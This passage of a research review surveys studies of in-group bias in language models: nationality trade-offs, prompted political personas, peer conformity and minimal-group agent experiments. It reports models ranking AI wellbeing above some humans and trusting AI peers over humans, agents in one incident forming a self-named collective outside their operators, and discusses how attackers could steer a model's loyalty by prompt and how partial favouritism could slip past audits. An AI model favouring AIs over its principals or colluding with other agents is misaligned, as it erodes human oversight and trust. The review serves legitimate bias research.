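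However, part of this fall may come from the change of prompt. A few models could be tested with both prompts. The tuned version of Gemma-7B had a hostility ratio of 8.66 with the bare prompt and 1.27 when a random web sentence came first. Dolly 2.0's favouritism also fell a lot with the second prompt, while PaLM 2's text-bison became more biased.

The fairest comparison uses three pairs of model families tested with the same bare prompt before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the hostility ratio by about a quarter and had no clear effect on favouritism. This suggests that the tuning developers used in those years removed some of the hostility but left most of the favouritism, perhaps because raters mark down open insults more reliably than mild partiality. Under the substrate claim, an attacker who starts from a finished chatbot therefore has less to work with than one who starts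 from a base model, because the part of the bias that best survives tuning doesn't involve an enemy.

### Chinese models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, ran a similar test in Mandarin on five base models and five instruction-tuned models. Several, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, are newer than any in Hu and colleagues' study. The team added "We typically", "We often" and "We believe" to the "We are" opening, used matching openings for "they", and collected 2,000 sentences per opening from each model, 240,000 in total.

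Written Mandarin has separate forms of "they" for men or mixed groups, for women, and for things. Liu and colleagues could therefore avoid sentences about objects and compare sentences about women with those about men or mixed groups.

All ten models favoured "we". In most of the tuned models, the ratios for favouritism and hostility were fairly close, and both were around 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hunyuan. The base models tended to show more hostility than favouritism. The gap between base and tuned models appears in Mandarin too, but tuning didn't bring the newer Chinese chatbots down to GPT-4's level. The difference from GPT-4 could be due to the language, the developers, the openings or the software that scored the tone, which the study can't separate.

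The base models also produced negative sentences about women more often, with odds 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for the feminine "they" as for the masculine one. This difference mostly disappeared in the tuned models, except in Qwen3-8B, where the ratio was about 1.5. The Qwen3-8B result is weak evidence because only 15 to 23% of its sentences passed the filter for short and repetitive text, compared with roughly 70 to 90% for the other tuned models. Liu and colleagues also used only one sentiment classifier, and if it scores the feminine pronoun itself as slightly more negative, some of the gender gap comes from the classifier rather than the language models.

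The next test used a Qwen3-8B model and 240 named groups, with openings such as "As old men, we believe" and "As old men, they believe". The paper gives two totals for the number of sentences, 57,600 and 144,000, which correspond to 20 and 50 sentences per opening for each group. The list of groups comes from *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*, which sorts them into 13 categories. Most categories had ratios above 1, though not always significantly. The gap was clearest for gender, education and nationality, and it reversed for ethnicity.

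Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the reversal, since developers may take particular care over ethnic groups. That's plausible for a chatbot, but the paper also describes the model in this test as the base version, which wouldn't have had much safety training. If the explanation is right, it would be evidence that a developer can change the bias for one kind of group and leave it alone for others, which would also help someone with worse intentions.

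### Choosing between nationalities

Forced choices avoid the problem that "they" doesn't refer to anyone in particular. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders so that a habit of picking "A" would cancel out.

From the answers they estimated how much the model valued each outcome. Every outcome x gets an average value μx and a spread σx, and the probability that the model picks x over y is

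P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%. If one set of values predicts nearly all the choices, the model's preferences are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency increased with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

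They then varied the number of lives at stake in each country and fitted a curve, value = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. Setting two countries' curves equal gives an exchange rate between their lives. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives equaled one Japanese life. Chinese lives ranked above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny preferring any country's people.

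These ratios depend heavily on the slope of the curve. If both countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (the difference in b) / a. With a difference of 2.3, a slope of 1 gives a rate of about 10 to 1, and a slope of 0.5 gives about 100 to 1. A model whose answers depend little on the number of lives can therefore produce a very large ratio from a modest preference. The order of the countries is safer evidence than the ratios.

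It is also unclear what question the model is answering, because the prompt describes each option as an observation about the world, and a model might choose the better piece of news. News that an American has recovered from malaria also implies that an American had malaria, which is unusual, whereas the disease is common in Nigeria. When critics reworded the prompt to remove this ambiguity, GPT-4o's preferences between countries became much weaker, and when it could choose a neutral option, it consistently treated the lives as equal. Letting a model reason before it answers reportedly also brings the ratios much closer to 1. The Center for AI Safety, where most of Mazeika's team worked, now publishes rankings made with a similar method but with the models' thinking mode turned off, so they measure something like a first reaction, which may differ from the answer a user gets.

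Newer models still give consistent answers within one version of the test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of countries to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The rankings correctly predicted 93% of the choices not used in the fitting. But the paper reports a "utility-behavior gap", so a model can rank countries reliably without being much motivated by that ranking.

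*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' choices hold up when researchers paraphrase the question or swap the options, but shift when they embed the question in a realistic use, such as help with a school essay. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but rankings within a category varied a lot. Exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

A shift of that size could easily reverse a preference of 2 to 1, though not one of 10 to 1. Half of the shifts were larger. An attacker who counted on a model's existing dislike of some country would therefore need to know that the dislike persists in the job the model will do. Auditors face the same difficulty, because a clean result in one setting is only weak evidence about another.

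### Whether models favour their developers' group

GPT-4o ranked Americans last among eleven nationalities in the original exchange-rate study, according to Arctotherium, a pseudonymous writer who re-ran the test on newer models in October 2025. The order was Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans, with a ratio of about 20 to 1 between the top and the bottom. We would not expect this ranking if American models had simply absorbed patriotism from their makers.

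Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, showed a similar pattern in the re-test. According to AIgazine, it valued a Nigerian life at 10.8 British lives and an American life at 0.59 in Arctotherium's figures, with only French and German lives valued lower. These figures come from one independent writer's test and share the problems of its method. The gap between Americans and Britons is small enough that a change of context might reverse it, but this is less likely for the much larger gap between Nigerians and Americans.

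This order could arise because the model gives more weight to people in poorer countries, because it responds to how surprising the news is, or because its developers overcorrected for the prejudices in its training text. A summary of the re-test in Arctotherium (2025) describes Grok as the only truly egalitarian model tested. Since Grok's developer is also American, and big models learn from much of the same web text, choices made after the first stage of training probably explain some of the difference.

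Whatever causes these preferences, it isn't loyalty to the developer's country. If they are real, someone training GPT-4o to favour Americans over Nigerians would be working against them. Liu and colleagues' results don't show whether Chinese models favour China, because each test compared "we" with "they" for the same nationality.

Mazeika and colleagues found some signs that GPT-4o favours AI systems. Its answers ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. The same doubts about wording and context apply. If the preference is real, it favours AIs over humans, so it wouldn't help a human principal who wanted the model's loyalty.

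The sentence-completion test doesn't reveal a fixed in-group either. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a version of GPT-2 completed "We are" by describing talented young people on their way up. The "we" referred to people the model had made up, not to OpenAI or the United States.

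## Experiments that assign an identity in the prompt

A model that hasn't been given an identity may use "we" for almost anyone. Several teams have therefore assigned models an identity in the prompt and measured whether the bias follows it.

### Taking a side on a questionnaire

Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, tested three older models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2) on 17 survey statements that measure individualism and collectivism, such as the view that one should live independently of others. Each model rated its agreement with every statement 100 times on a scale from 1 to 9, with and without a persona. The persona was someone who cared far more about individualism in the English, French and German prompts, and far more about collectivism in the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones.

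Dong and colleagues counted a rise in agreement with the persona's values as in-group bias, and a fall in agreement with the opposite values as out-group bias. On average, GPT-3.5's agreement with the persona's values rose by 1.15 points and its agreement with the opposite values fell by 3.96. The figures were 0.78 and 4.06 for Gemini, and 1.71 and 3.15 for Llama. The team concluded that the models rejected the out-group's values more strongly than they endorsed the in-group's, which is roughly the reverse of what most research on people would predict.

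However, the scale made this result very likely. GPT-3.5 already agreed with nearly everything before it received a persona, so its agreement with its own side's values could rise by only 1.54 points on average, while its agreement with the other side's could fall by 6.5. The actual rise was about 75% of the maximum possible, and the actual fall was about 61%. A second test, on US politics, avoided most of this problem for the Republican persona, because GPT-3.5 began by mildly disagreeing with conservative statements. The two shifts were then almost the same size. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement rose by 1.71 for conservative statements and fell by 1.79 for liberal ones.

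Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, ran a similar political test on GPT-4o. Their prompt described the model as a Republican or a Democrat and included a line about its beliefs about government services.

| Identity in the prompt | Agreement with Republican statements | Agreement with Democratic statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 | 3.96 in favour of Democratic statements |
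| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 | 1.44 in favour of Republican statements |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 | 5.38 in favour of Democratic statements |

The team proposed having a model take the disfavoured side's viewpoint as a remedy for bias, since giving GPT-4o a Republican identity reduced the gap from 3.96 to 1.44. An instruction not to discriminate on political grounds reduced it only to 3.00, and a vaguer reminder to avoid bias reduced it to 3.78. But under the Republican identity, the remaining gap favoured Republicans, so the method is a rather crude way to make a model fair. The result is better evidence that a prompt can change which side a model takes.

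It's weaker evidence of hostility, because a model that has learned what Republicans tell pollsters could give these answers without treating any Democrat worse. A test on gender measured hostility more directly, using statements that insult men or women, such as "Women are too easily offended." When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o to suppose it was a man, it still disagreed with both kinds of insult, but more firmly with those about men (its average went from −1.06 to −1.80) and less firmly with those about women (from −2.58 to −2.08). The gap between the two shrank from 1.52 to 0.28. A plain instruction not to discriminate reduced it almost as much, to 0.43. When told to suppose it was a woman, GPT-4o also rejected insults to women slightly less firmly than it did without an assigned gender, which is the opposite of in-group favouritism.

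The size of the shift depended a lot on the wording. A party label alone, or the description without the label, shifted GPT-4o in the same direction, but much less. When the prompt gave it both party identities, it still preferred the Democratic statements, whichever identity came first. In the earlier study, GPT-3.5's average shift against the other culture's values was 3.96 points when each question came in a fresh session and 2.30 points when all the previous questions and answers stayed in the conversation. These results suggest that the model's default lean and the rest of the conversation can weaken the effect of an assigned identity.

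### Conservative and liberal personas

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, again used "We are" and "They are" sentences, with newer models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1 and Grok-3. GPT-4.1 scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for solidarity with "us" or hostility to "them". The team then told the models to consider themselves conservatives or liberals in US politics and repeated the test.

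GPT-4.1's hostility score was 45.2 with no persona, 68.6 as a liberal and 87.2 as a conservative. Either persona raised the score by more than the 18.6 points between the two personas. Some of this rise probably occurred because a persona made the models write about politics, where "they" usually means opponents. Without a persona, the words most closely associated with "they" included "lovely", "dancing" and "multicolored", so many of the sentences can't have been about a rival group.

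The conservative persona scored higher on hostility than the liberal one in all five models. The difference was 18.6 points for GPT-4.1, 8.9 for Grok-3, 7.1 for DeepSeek-3.1 and 3.3 for Llama-3.1. The liberal persona tended to show more solidarity, most clearly in Llama-3.1 (92.2 against 76.3), although the two personas scored about the same in DeepSeek-3.1 and Grok-3.

This is thin support for a general contrast between conservatives and liberals, because each side had one short prompt. Thousands of sentences generated from "Consider yourself a Conservative" give a precise measurement of that prompt's effect, but the prompt may lead a model to write more like a television pundit than an ordinary voter. A prompt describing a churchgoing farmer who votes Republican might produce quite different sentences about "them". Prama and colleagues describe the personas as examples.

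The scoring is another weakness, because GPT-4.1's scores differed from human ratings by 12.6 points on average, more than most of the differences between the personas. Random errors would mostly cancel out over so many sentences, but a consistent bias could distort the comparison. GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same developer, leaned towards Democratic statements, so GPT-4.1 might score the same insult as more hostile when a conservative makes it. Researchers could check this by swapping the party names in the sentences and having GPT-4.1 score them again.

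Some of the paper's other results don't fit the contrast either. In OLMoE, a small open model, the two personas were almost equally hostile (22.1 for the conservative and 20.1 for the liberal), and the conservative showed about twice as much solidarity. The paper also gives scores for three models before the team trained them to be less biased. Of these, only Gemma-2 was clearly more hostile as a conservative. LLaMA-7b was about equally hostile with either persona, and GPT-2 was slightly more hostile as a liberal. LLaMA-7b and Gemma-2 also showed more solidarity as conservatives. The claim that conservative personas are more hostile therefore holds in the main test but not reliably outside it, and the claim that liberal personas show more solidarity is even weaker.

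Prama and colleagues found that when the prompt also told the persona to write about the opposing party, hostility increased by an average of 9.1% for liberals and 7.7% for conservatives, with a range of 1.19 to 21.76% across models. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1 changed by less than 5%, though Llama-3.1 already scored above 90, so it had little room to rise. Most of the hostility seems to have come from the party identity alone, which would help an attacker whose target is the usual rival of a well-known group. The team didn't measure whether the same personas also became colder towards groups outside party politics.

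### Whom an agent believes

A model playing a character can easily write rude sentences about opponents, and this may not affect anything else it does. *Truth or Tribe* tested whether an assigned identity also changes what a model accepts as true.

One agent receives a persona, for example a 35-year-old software engineer, and answers a multiple-choice question alone. It then sees the answers of two peer agents, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, and answers again. A language model created the peers' personas by writing six variants of each original persona, ranging from "completely unrelated" to "almost same". The experimenters chose the peers' answers and randomised their order.

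In the main test both peers were wrong, and they gave different wrong answers. The measure of bias was

bias = P(agent adopts the similar peer's wrong answer) − P(agent adopts the dissimilar peer's wrong answer)

and the study calculated it only for questions that the agent had answered correctly by itself. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions, the bias was 20.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 20.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 35.5 for Qwen3-8B when the two peers differed most in similarity. When they differed least, it was 4.3, 1.0 and 0. A strong effect therefore needed one peer who was nearly the agent's double and another who had nothing in common with it.

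A simpler version, with only one peer, shows how much of this is ordinary conformity. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer from a dissimilar peer 30.8% of the time and from a similar peer 38.3% of the time, so similarity added 7.5 percentage points. Qwen3-8B usually adopted the wrong answer from either kind of peer, at rates of 72.6% for dissimilar peers and 75.5% for similar ones.

Similarity mattered more when only one of two peers was right. When the peers differed most, GPT-4o's accuracy was 52.8% if both were wrong. It rose to 58.0% if only the dissimilar peer was right and to 87.0% if only the similar peer was right. The preference for the similar side persisted when there were three dissimilar peers and only one similar peer.

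*Truth or Tribe* attributes this to identity, since identical wrong answers were more persuasive from similar peers and the bias nearly disappeared when the experimenters hid the peers' personas. But the similar peers may also have seemed more expert. In the paper's sample prompt, the software engineer hears from a data scientist who values systematic problem-solving and from an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. It makes sense to trust the data scientist on a technical question, whoever is asking. Hiding the personas removes information about both expertise and identity, so it can't show which one caused the bias. A better test would give the agent the artist's persona and a physics question. If it then followed another artist over a physicist, expertise couldn't explain the choice.

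GPT-4o also showed more bias in subjects where its unaided accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.70 across 57 academic subjects). Newer models get far more of these questions right, so they might show less bias on them but still show it on problems near the limit of their ability.

The study tried three prompt-based remedies on GPT-4o. The simplest and most effective was an instruction to judge answers by their factual correctness and ignore any shared background with the peer. It removed much of the identity's effect, which isn't surprising, since the identity was also created by a sentence in the prompt. Making the agent argue for and against each answer came second, and making it imagine the advice of a logician and a sceptic came third.

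### When the line runs between AIs and people

All the identities so far were human, and the models were only playing them. A model doesn't have to pretend to be an AI, so an in-group bias based on that identity could be a problem for a human principal.

The restraint towards humans that Wang and colleagues found held whether each gain for the agent's own group meant a loss half as large, equally large or twice as large for the other group, so a reluctance to do disproportionate harm doesn't fully explain it. The agents' choices moved back to the middle columns, which treated both groups roughly evenly, and did not go on to favour humans.

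Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on what the agent believes, because it could return when agents were unsure whether they were really dealing with people. Changing a description tests belief only indirectly, and the word "human" might prompt a model to be fair without it forming any settled view of who is there. This may not matter much in practice, because either way the restraint depends on information in the agent's context, which can be missing even when a human is present. For example, an employee's request might reach an agent through two other pieces of software, with nothing to show that a person wrote it.

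Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, also compared AI and human groups, but with a different kind of task. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label. This rose significantly, to 17.4%, when the prompt described the peers as AI assistants like the model itself. The rate was 11.8% when the prompt described them as humans, which wasn't significantly different from the unlabelled case.

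The models trusted AI peers somewhat more but did not clearly trust humans less. They did trust other out-groups less. Conformity fell to 6.9% when a model from another family faced a majority of GPT models, and to 4.2% when the majority belonged to a team of another colour. Humans therefore seem to be an unusual out-group. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may protect humans from this loss of trust, or that models assume unlabelled participants in a study are human, in which case the baseline was already a human majority. If the second explanation is right, the experiment provides little evidence about whether models treat humans specially, though the extra trust in AI peers would remain.

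These effects are much smaller than the ones in people. The paper cites a 1990 experiment in which participants went along with an obviously wrong majority 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when the majority belonged to their own group, and 8% when it belonged to another group. Asking the models to reason before answering halved their baseline conformity to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. Many agents now reason by default, so they may show little of this bias on questions with checkable answers. A small, cheap model that answers immediately is more likely to show it.

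A peer who gave the right answer didn't free the models from the majority, although a single ally often does this for people. When the majority came from the model's own group and the lone dissenter from the other group, conformity to the wrong answer rose to 21.4%, averaged over the three ways of drawing the groups. This backfire was weakest when the dissenter was human, but human dissenters didn't greatly reduce conformity either, which is awkward for a human who wants to correct an agent.

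Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that language models favour communications generated by language models. This could be a form of group bias or a preference for a familiar style. The difference matters for loyalty because, if a model responds to style, a rival can benefit by having a chatbot write his messages, while a principal who writes his own instructions gets no advantage from being the principal.

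AI agents may also form groups without being assigned to them. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face hack, which reported that OpenAI's agents came to call themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and put strong pressure on one another to conform. This is one incident, and the agents could have adopted a shared name simply because they were working together on a task, but the group did not include the people running them.

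### A boundary that a sentence can move

These experiments support the claim that prompts can shift a model's group bias. One or two sentences changed which party GPT-4o's answers agreed with, and other prompts changed which peers' claims a model accepted. An attacker who controls a model's prompt wouldn't have to train the model to make it favor a different group, at least for groups that appear often in human text.

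Other people can also assign the model an identity through prompts. A company might secretly instruct its assistant to think of itself as a patriot of some country, and then a customer might ask it to answer as a neutral judge, or another agent might greet it as a fellow AI. None of these experiments had rival parties trying to set a model's identity over a long conversation. The closest was the prompt that assigned GPT-4o both Republican and Democratic identities, and its answers followed its default lean. An attacker's chosen identity might persist better if it agrees with the model's default lean.

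A persona can also put the in-group boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a hospital director gives an agent the persona of an experienced nurse so that it will side with her staff against a rival hospital. If the agent trusts people who resemble its persona, it may trust a nurse at the rival hospital more than it trusts the director. To prevent this, the director would need a persona that resembles her and differs from everyone she wants the agent to distrust, which is hard because rivals usually have a lot in common.

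She could instead name herself in the prompt and tell the agent to serve her regardless of its persona. That might work, but the agent would then be following an instruction about one person, and its bias towards nurses would contribute very little.

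## Experiments in which agents divide points between labelled groups

A persona such as "Republican" or "experienced nurse" comes with many associations, so a model that takes sides may be responding to what it knows about Republicans or nurses, not to group membership itself. Tajfel avoided this problem in experiments on people by using labels that meant almost nothing. Several papers from 2026 used such labels with language-model agents and reported that the agents still favoured their own group. A reply from October 2026 argued that the label has rather little effect once an agent has to give something up to favour its group, and that agents mostly copy what they have seen their group do.

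### Kappas and Tilons

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, put 20 agents in a simulated society and divided them evenly into two groups, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent dealt with another that the program picked at random. It could compliment the other agent, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticise it, gossip or stay neutral. Each agent held a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5. Each action changed the scores by a fixed amount, such as an increase of 0.15 for a compliment or 0.20 for cooperation. Because the pairing was random, agents could favour members of their own group only by treating them better when they met.

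Lee ran six open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times in each condition. With the labels hidden, none of the models trusted one group noticeably more than the other. With the labels visible, all six treated their own group better. The main measure was

gap per turn = average trust change towards own group − average trust change towards the other group

The weighted difference between how models treated their own group and outsiders ranged from 0.011 for OLMo-2 to 0.054 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B complimented members of its own group 14.6 percentage points more often than it complimented outsiders, and it cooperated with its own group 15.8 points more often. Weighting compliments by 0.15 and cooperation by 0.20 gives (0.146 × 0.15) + (0.158 × 0.20), or about 0.054.

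By the last turn, Qwen3's agents trusted their own group 0.100 more than the other group, and OLMo-2's agents trusted theirs 0.014 more. Lee reports effect sizes of d = 0.84 to 4.52, compared with an average of 0.32 for human cooperation, but warns against reading them on the usual scale. Lee calculated them from matched pairs of simulations, which removes much of the random variation. The simulation also amplified small differences. A compliment raised trust on both sides, and each agent saw its own trust scores in its prompt, so early favouritism could encourage more favouritism.

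When the labels were visible, the agents mostly stayed neutral towards outsiders where they would have complimented or helped an insider. No model criticised or gossiped more overall than when the labels were hidden. The hidden-label runs also provide a neutral baseline, which the sentence-completion tests lacked. For Falcon-3, average trust was about 0.671 with the labels hidden. With the labels visible, trust in the agents' own group was almost unchanged at 0.670, while trust in the other group fell slightly to 0.624.

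Lee worries that an ordinary audit would miss this. Making the labels visible changed how often Llama-3.1 chose any given action by at most 0.6 percentage points, so an auditor who counted compliments and criticisms without checking who received them would see nothing unusual. A partially loyal assistant could pass a similar audit if it helped most people well and gave its principal's rivals slightly less help.

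In another condition, agents could cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten of their own turns. Average bias fell in all six models, from 0.100 to 0.062 in Qwen3, although the older theory that scarcity causes hostility predicts a rise. The limit may have caused some of this fall directly, by restricting one of the two actions through which Qwen3 had favoured its group.

Lee concludes that the models absorbed these dynamics from human text. This is plausible, but the study can't separate the influence of human text from that of later training. It compared finished models without varying their training data, and it left out base models because they couldn't reliably answer in the required format. Lee also recorded the reasons agents gave for their actions. Agents mentioned the group names in 6.9 to 30.5% of these explanations when the labels were visible, and in under 1.1% when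 they were hidden. Lee takes this as evidence that the models deliberately used the categories. However, most of the explanations didn't mention groups, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

A small bias could also spread as agents influence one another. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which an agent trusts a speaker more after agreeing with it and less after disagreeing. A biased agent adds an amount b to the agreement it perceives when the speaker shares its label, and subtracts b when the speaker doesn't. When the researchers varied b and the share of biased agents, some populations split along group lines, while others split into two camps of opinion unrelated to the labels. The second kind of split would not help an attacker who wanted distrust to fall on one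 group, because agents would distrust whoever disagreed with them.

The learning rules have some support from tests on a language model, where they predicted the direction of 94.7% of changes in opinion and 86.0% of changes in trust. But the populations consisted of learners much simpler than a language model, and the researchers built the bias into them, so the results show what a group bias could do if agents had one.

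### Other minimal-group results

Lee's other 2026 paper, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, uses a design closer to Tajfel's original. Agents sorted into arbitrary groups made a single allocation to recipients they had not dealt with before, and they favoured their own group. Wang and colleagues found the same favouritism using payoff matrices like Tajfel's.

Models sometimes refuse to divide the points. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B refused in 23.8% of trials in one version of the task when it had no persona, compared with 2.5% with an agreeable persona and 1.9% with a disagreeable one. If researchers calculate favouritism only from completed allocations, they leave out these refusals and could mistake a persona's effect on the refusal rate for an effect on bias.

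The description "human-like" also needs some care, because a model can favour its own group, as people do, without giving amounts that resemble theirs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models on standard economic games. None matched how much people give in the dictator game, where one player decides how to split money with another.

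### What happens when giving has a cost

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, objects that in all the published one-shot minimal-group experiments on language models, the agent gave up nothing of its own when it gave points to others. Neither did the boys in Tajfel's experiments, so the language-model experiments were faithful to the original in this respect. But favouritism that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence that an agent cares about its group, because a model can recognise a story about two teams and simply play its part.

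Each of Chen's societies had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other. Each agent had a log, which Chen calls its history, of what it gave, what it received and from whom, and which group everyone belonged to. After ten rounds, the log had about thirty entries.

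Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions about two candidates, one from each group. These were separate calls to the model with no memory of one another, so Chen could show or withhold the history and the labels. In the costless version, the agent split ten points between the candidates and received nothing either way. In the costly version, it could also keep points for itself, so every point it gave was a point it lost. Chen measured

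favouritism = points to the in-group candidate − points to the out-group candidate

label effect = favouritism with labels and no history − favouritism with neither

history effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels and no history

The results for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, show why the two versions lead to different conclusions. In the costless version, the label effect was 6.23 points. If the model had no preference without labels or history, this means the insider got about 8.1 points on average and the outsider about 1.9. The history added only 0.42 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. One would conclude from these figures alone that the label accounts for almost all of the bias.

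In the costly version, the label effect fell to 1.84 and the history added 3.77, for a total gap of 5.61. The history also made the agent favour strangers with its group's label over strangers with the other label by 3.49 points more than it did without a history. It had never dealt with any of these strangers, so it can't simply have been repaying them.

The wording of the version in which the agent has no stake explains part of the difference. When Chen deleted the sentence telling the agent that it would receive nothing either way, the share of splits that gave everything to one side fell from more than half to 25%. Adding the option to keep points reduced that share to zero. Chen suggests that a choice between two teams, with nothing at stake for the model, leads it to play the role of a team member.

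However, the drop from 6.23 to 1.84 probably overstates how much of the partiality disappeared. An agent that keeps eight of its ten points and gives the other two to its own group has a gap of only 2, even though it gave outsiders nothing. In Chen's test of the wording, the agent kept about four points and divided the other six. If gpt-4.1-mini did the same here, its gap was about 31% of what it gave away, compared with 62% in the version where it kept none. The label would then have lost about half its influence, rather than 70%. The history effect remains large after this correction, because a total gap of 5.61 is at least 56% of what the agent gave away, even if it gave away all ten points.

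Most of the other OpenAI models behaved similarly. In 12 of the 15, the label effect was above 3 points when giving had no cost, and it fell by roughly 2 to 7 points when giving had a cost. In the costly version, the history effect was positive in 13 models and between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of them. Those 11 include o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, so reasoning didn't remove this bias, although it removed most of the group effects that Soffer and colleagues measured.

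The history effect peaked after only two rounds in GPT-5.6 Luna (6.6 points) and GPT-5.6 Terra (7.4 points), while several other models were still becoming more biased after ten or more. The effect was also stronger for an agent in a minority of three than for one in a majority of nine (5.8 against 4.3 points).

The result for gpt-4.1-mini depends on the prompt's wording, though. When Chen reran the tests with four wordings, this model's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 under the one in plain prose. Only the nine stronger models kept a history effect above 2 points under every wording. The label effect in the costly version stayed small under all four, so the finding that costs weaken the label effect seems more reliable than any exact figure for the history effect.

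### Hidden labels and new names

When Chen removed the labels from the final decision but left the history in place, many agents still favoured members of their own group. This could reflect a group bias that persists without labels, but the agents could also have used the history to identify each member's group. For example, if the history records that A3 was on the Blue team, an agent can still identify A3's team when the final decision shows only the name "A3".

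Chen tested this by giving the same two candidates new random names while the agent's log kept the old ones. Without visible labels, the agent could no longer match the candidates to anyone in its log, and favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, it fell from 6.58 to 0.11. When the labels were visible, the new names made no difference in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, because the label already showed which side each candidate was on. An agent therefore needs either a label or a familiar name to favour its own side.

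Chen presents this as a correction to Lee, but Lee's claim about audits was different. Lee's agents showed no bias when the labels were hidden throughout, and the audits Lee had in mind counted actions without checking who received them. Lee's warning about such audits still holds. Chen's test shows that a bias may still depend on labels even if it persists after someone deletes them.

An agent that relies on labels can also be fooled by false ones. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied agents whose prompts named each participant's model family, sometimes incorrectly. The effect on cooperation depended on the name in the prompt, even when it was wrong. An outsider might therefore escape an agent's bias by claiming to be an insider, and an ally with the wrong label might suffer from it. A principal who wanted an agent to be hostile only to the intended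 target would need a reliable way to check who belongs to which group.

### Histories that Chen wrote

In the earlier experiments, the agents produced their own history, so a bias in the first round could affect all later rounds. Chen next wrote the histories in advance. In a polarized history, each group favoured itself. In an even-handed history, everyone split the points equally. In a reversed history, the agent's own group favoured the other group. A fourth history was polarized except that the insider whom the agent would later judge had been stingy to the agent, and the outsider had been generous. Two more showed only part of the polarized history, either the agent's own past choices or everyone else's.

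The table reports how much six of the eighteen models favoured their own group in the costly version, with labels hidden in the final decision. A negative number means the agent gave more to the outsider.

| History | gpt-4.1-mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarized | 5.97 | 8.96 | 5.61 | 7.21 | 5.74 | 0.83 |
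| Even-handed | 1.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reversed | −5.04 | −9.01 | −6.72 | −5.44 | −5.91 | −3.23 |
| Stingy insider, generous outsider | 4.31 | −8.85 | −7.51 | −0.24 | −4.80 | −4.02 |
| Own choices only | 5.07 | 6.33 | 0.23 | 5.23 | 1.61 | −0.28 |
| Others' choices only | 4.21 | 8.43 | 4.96 | 6.52 | 3.63 | 0.65 |

After an even-handed history, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in every model. After a reversed history, every model favoured the other group. These results weaken the suspicion that models are repeating what they have read about minimal-group experiments, because an agent doing that would favour its own group whatever history it had seen.

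Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have watched their group do, use group labels to apply it to strangers, and set it aside when they have better information about an individual. The results from the stingy-insider history support the last claim, since eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, though the four smallest still favored their own group.

However, some of these results fit repayment just as well as conformity. In a polarized history, insiders have usually been generous to the agent, so an agent that rewards whoever treated it well will favour insiders without following any norm. With a reversed history, the same agent will favour outsiders. Repayment can't be the whole explanation, because most models still showed favouritism when the history included only their own choices. But copying one's own past choices isn't quite conformity to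 a group either, and may be closer to a language model's ordinary tendency to continue a pattern. The best evidence for conformity is that agents treated labelled strangers as they had treated known members of the same groups, though even this could be because they expected strangers from a generous group to be generous too.

### The newest models

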